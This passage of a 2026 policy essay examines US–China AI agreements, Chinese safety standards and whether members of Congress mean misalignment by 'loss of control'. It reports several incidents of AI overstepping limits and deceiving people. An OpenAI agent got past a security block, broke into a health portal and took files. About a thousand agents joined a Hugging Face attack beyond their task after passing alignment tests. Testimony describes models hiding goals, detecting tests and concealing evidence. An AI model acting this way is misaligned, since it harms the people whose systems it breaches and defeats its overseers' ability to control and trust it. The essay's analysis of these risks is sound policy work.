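| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
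| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Hotline | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two accounts agree almost word for word except on the name, so the governments had evidently settled what they would do but not what to call it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh and records no agreement on the name.

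The American name misleads anyone who knows the research. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems that far exceed people. According to CCTV News, on 29 September he ordered the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", saying that "artificial" means fake and the technology is real. An alignment researcher who saw only the American name might conclude that Trump and Xi had opened the narrow dialogue on superintelligence that Mark Beall had proposed to Congress in 2025. But a dialogue on "SI" in Trump's sense could be entirely about deepfakes and customer-service chatbots.

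Neither text contains a promise about human control, though Xi had raised the subject himself during the visit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes his phrase in its headline, which also reports that Trump was resisting curbs. Xi also told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is about weaponization.

#### What counts as an incident?

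Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the new channel. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already operating.

The channel could be useful even if the two governments never agree on which danger it should address. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when a security system blocked it. According to CCTV News, the agent found a way into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised in September. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether an American company had lost control of its software or American spies were attacking them, and the two may look alike from inside the victim's network.

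A phone call could help with either. An American official could warn that an agent had escaped and explain how to block it. A Chinese hawk wouldn't need to believe in runaway AI to want that call, since it might prevent a war over a misunderstanding. He would still have to decide whether to believe the American, because a government that really had launched an attack could use the same excuse.

### November 2026: what did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

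Two months later, accounts of the leaders' next meeting differed on the substance as well as the name.

Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" so that AI stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view rather than as an agreement. The same report uses the words "The two sides agreed" to introduce an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It includes Trump's remarks on Taiwan and on good relations, but nothing he said about AI.

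Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but hadn't gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump had renamed all AI "superintelligence" two months earlier, so it isn't clear whether they had talked about machines that surpass people or about AI in general.

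On the day Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control AI. The two positions aren't direct opposites, because Trump was objecting to international regulators having power over American companies and didn't recommend letting machines run themselves. But Xi's aim requires someone who can make developers comply, and Trump was rejecting one candidate, international regulators.

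The most specific account came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had made an agreement about military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he limited this to AI acting autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

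These versions would have different effects. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while a rule about launching "major" operations might not, since somebody would have approved the operation before the drone took off. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it describes both an officer who has ten seconds to veto a machine's choice and one who picks the target and uses the machine to check the map.

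CCTV News recounts a case, originally reported by CNN, which shows that human involvement guarantees little. During a patrol in international waters, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the military began preparing to intercept and board the ship as a nuclear threat. An officer looked again, found that AI had helped write the report, and discovered the mistake. Bessent's rule would have changed nothing, because people were involved throughout, including the analyst who passed on the error. The officer prevented the boarding because he checked the evidence behind the report.

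No written statement from either government records the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Xi may have agreed in conversation and Chinese officials chose to leave it out of their written statements, or Bessent may have made Xi's general remark about human control sound more definite than it was. Bessent had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, because he had described it as one of the trip's major achievements.

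Bessent's praise for the promise to China also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's refusal, nine months earlier, to let Anthropic set a similar-sounding limit by forbidding the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The two can be reconciled, because the Pentagon objected to a supplier making the rule, and a president may promise a limit that he won't let a contractor impose. But officers can't follow a rule that exists only in a television interview.

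| Promise | Who has made it | In writing? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes, by both governments | AI that warns, advises or plans |
| People take part in military decisions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent, November 2026 | No | What counts as "major" and as "involved" |
| All AI stays under human control | Xi, November 2026, and earlier Chinese documents | Yes, by China alone | Which people, and how |

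The third promise is closest to the alignment researchers' concern. It is also the only one that would cover an agent that escapes from a company's test, because it can apply where no soldier or missile is involved. China makes the promise in general terms, and the United States hasn't joined China in making it.

### What do Chinese texts say about loss of control?

Chinese documents written mainly for a Chinese audience are more detailed than the summit statements. In September 2025, a national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency centre issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It considers the possibility that AI could escape human direction and threaten people's survival, a possibility the 2024 Chinese delegation had called academic. However, the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty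 for ignoring it.

The framework also applies *shikong*, "loss of control", to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might get that knowledge from a model. Americans would normally call this weaponization or proliferation. The ambiguity that could confuse a US defence official therefore also exists in Chinese, within a single document.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* guides party officials' thinking on policy, so the essay matters more than a professor's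 article would, though it doesn't bind any company.

China's AI safety standards that set pass marks are mostly not about human control. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, found that the state's AI safety standards also serve political censorship. The clearest example is the standard for generative AI services, which again concerns *anquan*. It sorts 31 risks into five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the first risk listed in it is inciting people to subvert state power. Companies must test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

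A model can pass all of this by declining to discuss the wrong subjects, but passing doesn't show whether it would resist being shut down. So when a Chinese company reports that its model passed a safety test, an alignment researcher needs to ask which test it was.

Chinese worries about runaway AI could be sincere despite the censorship, because a party that insists on obedience from its chatbots has good reason to fear a system that obeys nobody. But the censorship makes it unclear who the humans in "human control" are. For the party, they would be its own officials, while an American might imagine engineers, voters or the user.

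### Does Beijing fear runaway AI or want to slow America?

On one reading, Chinese leaders support limits because they now share the fear. CCTV News broadcast the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton comparing AI to nuclear war, which Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent because neither wanted it. Hinton said no country wants AI to take over everything. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes a Chinese case for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents increased.

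The other reading is that Beijing wants limits because they would slow the country in the lead. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, presented this case in July 2026. The argument has some logic, because if China is about seven months behind, as Mahmood estimated, it gains from anything that delays the leader.

Each side has accused the other of this trick. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for limits on the most advanced AI, Trump dismissed existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The two accusations can't both be right, and they suggest that officials in each capital were judging the warnings by whom they might benefit rather than by whether they were true.

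Some of the evidence fits both readings. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". Beijing would complain about barriers whether or not it feared runaway AI, because export controls hurt it. The *CCTV* programme's stories about reckless AI came from OpenAI and the US military, so they could frighten Chinese viewers about AI or just make America look bad.

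The 2024 talks are more informative, because American officials raised the subject of runaway AI themselves and the Chinese side dismissed it. If Beijing had already wanted to use runaway AI as an excuse to slow America, this was an ideal opportunity. So the strategy, if there is one, must be more recent. Chinese leaders may have changed their minds because of the incidents since then, or because they noticed that American companies had started asking for limits.

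We could learn more from what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model more capable than the best American one. American companies would have to stop at once, but Chinese companies could keep going for about seven months until they caught up. Beijing might sign because it feared runaway AI or only because it wanted to close the gap, so its signature would prove little. If everyone instead had to stop on the same day, China would give up its chance to catch up for as long as the deal lasted. If Beijing accepted that and let inspectors into Chinese data centres to check, it would be hard to doubt that it feared runaway AI.

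A refusal would be weaker evidence, because a Chinese leader could fear runaway AI but fear permanent American superiority more. American hawks who take loss of control seriously make the same calculation about China.

Rules for Chinese companies would also be revealing, since they would burden China without slowing the United States. The party's 2,000 questions and 95% refusal rate show that it can write a precise test for something it cares about. It could write one for whether a model resists shutdown or hides its goals, and block the release of models that fail. The incident channel offers a smaller test of China's motives, because a government that wanted only to slow America would have no reason to use it to report that a Chinese model had got out of control.

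## Have lawmakers come to share the researchers' meaning?

It is easier to tell what American lawmakers fear than what Beijing fears, because members of Congress explain themselves in public and put their names to bills and letters. Many more of them talked about runaway AI in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported in September that dozens of members from both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models. Some lawmakers clearly meant what alignment researchers mean. Others were thinking of hackers or China, and several gave too little detail to tell.

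### A test that bans the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell whether people really disagree or only use a word differently. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

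Meanings are often harder to separate than this, so Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and having the two sides look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. The sentence has to be part of the original argument, which roughly means that two reasonable sides who came to agree on whether it is true would agree on the original question too. The argument is about more than a word if they find such a sentence, and probably verbal if they can't. The exception is an idea so basic that the language has no other way to express it. "Control" isn't such an idea, since English has plenty of other ways to describe a machine that nobody can switch off.

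Chalmers adds that agreement can also be merely verbal, when people endorse the same sentence only because they understand a key term differently. Banning the term can reveal this too. Two senators who both say "We must not lose control of AI" would have to say instead "We must not build a machine that nobody can stop" or "We must not let China get the best AI". If each senator endorses both replacements, they haven't misunderstood each other.

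This suggests two checks for a member of Congress:

1. Can the member describe the danger without "control" or "security"? The description has to involve an AI system doing something that nobody told it to do.
2. Does the member back a measure that only this danger would justify, such as slowing an American laboratory?

Support for a verified agreement with China to stop development is weaker evidence, because such a freeze would preserve America's lead and a hawk who trusted the inspectors could want it too. Nor does failing the second check prove that a member misunderstands the danger. A member may understand it fully and still oppose slowing down because the remedy looks worse.

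### Khanna's two nightmares

Ro Khanna's emphasis changed a good deal during 2026. At a China committee hearing on 16 April about Chinese theft of American AI, he pressed witnesses about distillation (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, 2026). In a letter that summer, he made two complaints about CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, that a China hawk could also have made: it had no permanent director at a "critical moment in PRC model development", and it wouldn't publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (quoted in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm*, 2026).

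By September OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace. Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join the American companies in slowing down until safeguards caught up. IANS reports that they didn't reply by his deadline of 22 September, so he wrote again.

Khanna's second letters used the phrase "lose control", but they also warned of "misaligned AI" setting off an economic, biological or nuclear crisis. He asked whether the companies were building AI that could improve itself, could disable a very advanced system, tested models on computers cut off from outside networks, and would let independent inspectors in. An engineer could answer these questions without knowing what he meant by "control", so Khanna passes the first check.

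Khanna wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at the same time. He asked for one assessment of whether America could respond if an advanced AI escaped, and another of how well Xi and the CCP understood catastrophic risks, including misalignment. He also wanted American agencies to monitor Chinese AI laboratories. A hawk would support that monitoring too, but an inspector verifying a pause would need much the same information.

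#### The hearing of 23 September

IANS describes a "congressional hearing" on 23 September about a binding and verifiable US–China agreement. This was very likely the shadow hearing that Khanna mentioned in December, when he recalled setting out principles for a treaty at the "previous shadow hearing" held by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). The minority party holds shadow hearings by itself, without the committee's formal powers. The committee's official list, *Hearings*, shows a hearing on import controls a week before the September event but nothing on the 23rd. IANS's report on the event, a week afterwards, names no witnesses and quotes no member except Khanna.

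So the hearing is evidence about Khanna, and perhaps about other Democrats on the committee, but it doesn't show that the committee's Republicans had taken up the subject. Their investigation that spring concerned American companies that build products on Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the two chairmen warned that relying on these models threatened critical infrastructure, and by a "national security" risk they meant a hostile supplier.

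#### Treaty terms

Khanna wanted global pauses on self-improving AI and on AGI, compulsory kill switches and audits, and a way to verify that Beijing complied. He had made the case to a conservative audience on 1 October in a Fox News opinion piece, *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (Khanna, 2026), which proposed a pause on "superintelligence". By December he was calling for a pause on "AGI", which he defined as AI that exceeds human abilities. Under that definition the two terms mean roughly the same thing, but under the more common one a pause on AGI would begin earlier, so treaty negotiators would have to choose a definition.

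Khanna passes the second check, though less clearly than it first appears. He already favoured talking to Beijing when he became the committee's senior Democrat in January. The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026) reports that he had voted against forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app and had visited China in September 2025. A treaty already suited his politics. But a liking for diplomacy doesn't explain kill switches, or a ban on self-improving AI that would bind Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek.

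Khanna still worries about China as well as about AI itself. At the Democrats' second shadow hearing, in December, he called losing the race to China "an economic and national security nightmare" and argued that Congress couldn't regulate the best AI if the best AI was Chinese. He also said that "whether we win or we lose, those risks could not be greater". One of his three witnesses was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about superintelligence. Yet Khanna's first proposal for quick action, to "save the Internet" from automated cyberattacks, mostly addresses people misusing AI. He conceded that a full treaty was unlikely while Trump was president.

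### Stating the danger plainly

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, explained the researchers' fear to Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September. His five-minute opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), never uses the ambiguous words "control" and "security", or the word "China".

He said that AI systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, and sometimes hide this. About a thousand agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. They knew it was outside their assigned task, and they had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand. He warned that if companies automate AI research, people will depend on AI-written explanations to understand what their systems are doing. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

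He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading it, and models are getting good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done.

Kokotajlo's remedies easily pass the second check. He wanted much more openness, and complained that OpenAI had given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, only six days on its premises to investigate a single incident. He also cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to perhaps 10%. The cut would slow two American companies whatever China did, so no hawk would propose it just to stay ahead of China.

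Kokotajlo's testimony, however clear, doesn't prove that his listeners agreed with him. Hawley had shown that he understood the danger a year earlier, when he and Richard Blumenthal wrote their bill, which covers AI that resists shutdown. According to a viewer's comment below Kokotajlo's published statement, Hawley also wanted clear legal liability for AI companies. Liability would cover many other harms, so his support for it adds little to the evidence from the bill.

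Several members of the House and Senate described the danger in their own words that month. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said people must "be able to turn off AI systems or agents that go rogue". His bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Lieu passes both checks, since an off switch on an American model does almost nothing to hold China back.

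Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also uses "control" in the researchers' sense. He warned that once AI surpasses human intelligence "it could escape our control", as Common Dreams (2026) reported, and he has also described the fear as AI "running the world". He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on AI that surpasses human cognition, and Sanders also wanted to pause AI development (Common Dreams, 2026). A pause might also protect jobs, another of his concerns, but the ban specifically targets superintelligence. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that he invited senators from both parties to hear Geoffrey Hinton and two other researchers on 16 September.

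Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a narrower bill. It would have the government write standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off every AI agent on a network. Lawler wanted people to "remain in control", and was thinking of agents like those that had escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. He passes the first check, but the second is harder to judge, because the same standards would help a company catch an agent sent by a Chinese spy.

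### Statements that fit more than one danger

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, spoke at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April, the same day as the China committee's hearing on theft. He asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He evidently doubted that winning would be enough, but his question contains neither "control" nor "security". He proposed nothing and didn't say whether the destruction would come from the AI itself, from terrorists or from a war with China.

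The answers hardly helped. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, took Crane to mean AI that kills people. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also recommended serious federal funding for safety research. The article reports that Mark Beall, who had warned Congress about superintelligence in 2025, told the group that America risked losing its competitive edge.

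John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried about a different kind of disobedience, in which a model refuses a lethal military order on moral grounds. A commander would say the AI was out of control, though its developer might say it was working as designed. McGuire's worry is closer to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic than to anything Kokotajlo described.

On 23 September, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland sent Trump a letter asking him to consider a mutual pause with China. They also wanted common testing rules, technical ways to verify compliance and meaningful human control of military AI. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted the pause mainly to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar harm, although their requests resemble the researchers' programme. Misuse is reason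 enough for a pause, so we can't tell from the letter how many of them also feared that a model might escape. Elizabeth Warren signed it three months after asking at the Senate hearing how worried to be about chips reaching China. She may have changed her priorities, or thought that a pause and limits on chips were both sensible.

Five days earlier, House Democrats had written a more cautious letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They asked for shared red lines, a crisis channel that could also be used to report "anomalous events", limits on the spread of advanced AI to others, and talks between researchers. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) quotes a passage about AI that people could use to create a pathogen or attack infrastructure. It also mentions AI researchers'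 warning that AI could endanger humanity, but doesn't explain how.

The signers included Lieu, who had called for off switches, and Casar, who wanted a ban on superintelligence. A joint letter contains only what every signer will accept, so it can be much weaker than some signers' own views.

John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who leads the Senate majority, was vaguer still. In *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026), from the Deseret News, he wanted guardrails against "the more advanced threats", which could have meant escaping agents or Chinese hackers. Even the word "safeguards" wasn't a reliable clue to which meaning a lawmaker intended in 2026. In June, *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026) had reported that senators warned America would lose its edge to China without stronger safeguards around AI, and the measures they discussed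 were chip controls.

| Who | Danger described | Measure | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna | Misaligned AI, among others | Verified global pause, kill switches | Passes | Passes |
| Lieu | Agents that "go rogue" | Compulsory off switches | Passes | Passes |
| Sanders | AI "running the world" | Ban on superintelligence | Passes | Passes |
| Lawler | Agents like those that escaped from tests | Standards for monitoring agents | Passes | Unclear |
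| Crane | "Our own destruction" | None | Unclear | Nothing to judge |
| Seventeen senators | Mainly misuse | Mutual pause, verification | Unclear | Unclear |
| House Democrats' letter | Mainly misuse | Red lines, crisis channel | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thune | "More advanced threats" | Unspecified guardrails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moolenaar | Chinese models in American products | Investigating the companies that use them | Fails | Fails |

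The results describe only these statements, and the speakers may understand more than they said. Moolenaar, for example, had chaired the June 2025 hearing, so he had heard about the danger the researchers describe.

### Members who understood but disagreed

Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former research scientist, thought the companies' warnings reflected "a false sense of urgency". He pointed out that executives "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own companies, and concluded that "there's something else going on there". *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) also quotes Brad Knott of North Carolina, who suspected big companies of using the government to suppress competition.

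Neither man seems to have mistaken the warning for one about theft or China. Downing didn't believe the claim, but he understood it. His argument only makes sense if the danger comes from the companies' own models, since stopping work in an American laboratory wouldn't stop it in a Chinese one.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, feared a "Chernobyl moment" and thought recent "warning shots" made action urgent. Without using the word "control", he and Downing would still disagree about how soon an AI system is likely to cause a disaster, so by Chalmers's method their dispute is about facts. If they settled how soon a disaster is likely, they would probably agree about the urgency.

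Downing's point about the executives is fair, and Kokotajlo made a similar one when he told senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed slowing down but hadn't meaningfully done it. Downing saw this as a reason to doubt the warnings, while Kokotajlo thought it showed that the government had to step in. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going. But an executive who wanted regulation only to hurt smaller competitors might say the same things. Kokotajlo proposed watching whether progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic slows.

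Other Republicans put China first. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, still wanted a special session on AI. Thune believed Congress could address the worst threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". The three disagreed about how a law would affect America's lead, and agreeing on a definition of "control" would not settle that.

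Leah Siskind's essay on the Hugging Face break-in, described earlier, is a similar case from outside Congress. She understood the danger, and her disagreement with the AI companies was about blame. In January, her employer, FDD (2026), had argued in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China was falling further behind in computing power. The essay and the testimony covered different subjects, so they don't necessarily show that anyone at FDD changed their mind.

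Two senators can define "loss of control" the same way and still vote differently. Suppose both take it to mean that people can't stop an AI system. Both also think that a pause by American companies alone would halve the chance of that happening, but would raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 20% to 50% (these numbers are invented).

The first senator thinks the chance of an AI escaping is 2%. By her estimate, the pause removes one percentage point of risk from AI and adds 30 points of risk from China, so she should support it only if an escape would be more than 30 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The second senator thinks the chance is 20%. By his estimate, the pause removes ten points of risk from AI, so he should support it if an escape would be more than three times as bad. The senators disagree about a fact, the chance of escape, and may also disagree about priorities, meaning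 how much worse one disaster would be than the other.

Real members of Congress differ on priorities in this way. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. Beyer might support a pause even if he accepted the first senator's low estimate, and Mace might oppose one even if she accepted the second senator's higher estimate.

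Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, had a third reason to race. He thought humankind might have been better off without AI, but added that "the cat's out of the bag". Someone who believes nobody can stop AI will see little point in a pause, however dangerous they think AI is.

### Counting Congress

These examples can't show how common each view is, because journalists quote members who say something striking, and members who write letters about AI are unusually interested in it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, tries to cover every member. Its author used one AI model, Claude, to search for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then gave each member separate scores for how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China.

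The scoring instructions for existential risk specified a danger to humanity, "not just the US", so fear of China doesn't count toward the score. The author found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most of the rest discussed AI with China in mind, and the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China.

Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The author lists 21 and gives each a short label, and the labels fall into these groups:

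| Label | Democrats and Sanders (an independent) | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI safety | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Partly or perhaps worried | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mostly or only worried about losing to China | 1 | 6 | 7 |

A third of the members who took AGI seriously were therefore thinking mainly about the race.

The quotations behind the middle and top rows vary considerably. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, compared AI to living organisms, many of which evolved to deceive. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, recalled what happened to the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both quotations pass the first check. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, talked about "bad guys" creating pandemics, which is a concern about misuse.

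Nathaniel Moran, who had seemed to think Beall's red line applied to China, later called for investment in "AI interpretability and control systems" to oversee automated AI research. That suggests he did care about keeping American systems correctable, though he still wasn't asking anyone to slow down.

The study has weaknesses. The author calls the scores noisy, checked only some of them, and wrote much of the code with AI. A model that scores concern for humanity may also count fear of a plague that people could cause on purpose with an obedient AI. Most importantly, the study appeared before the Hugging Face break-in and the September letters, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show what changed afterwards.

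Surveys don't show whether lawmakers have come to share the researchers' meaning. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a mixture of federal and state AI rules, but this doesn't show which danger they had in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology asked better questions, but it surveyed 111 national-security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and academics, rather than members of Congress. Its report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026), acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

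One question was how high the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be before a respondent stopped pushing for American leadership in AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the actual chance was already at or above their own limit. For instance, someone who would accept a 5% risk and estimated the real one at 8% would be among the 61%. The survey closed before the 2026 incidents.

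Some of the answers still depend on how respondents interpret a phrase. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says respondents were very confident that AI would operate "outside of human control" within ten years. A military officer could take that to mean a drone flying without a pilot, while an alignment researcher could take it to mean a system nobody can stop. A survey of Congress would do better to describe the system and what it does, then ask each member how likely this is and how much of America's lead they would give up to prevent it.
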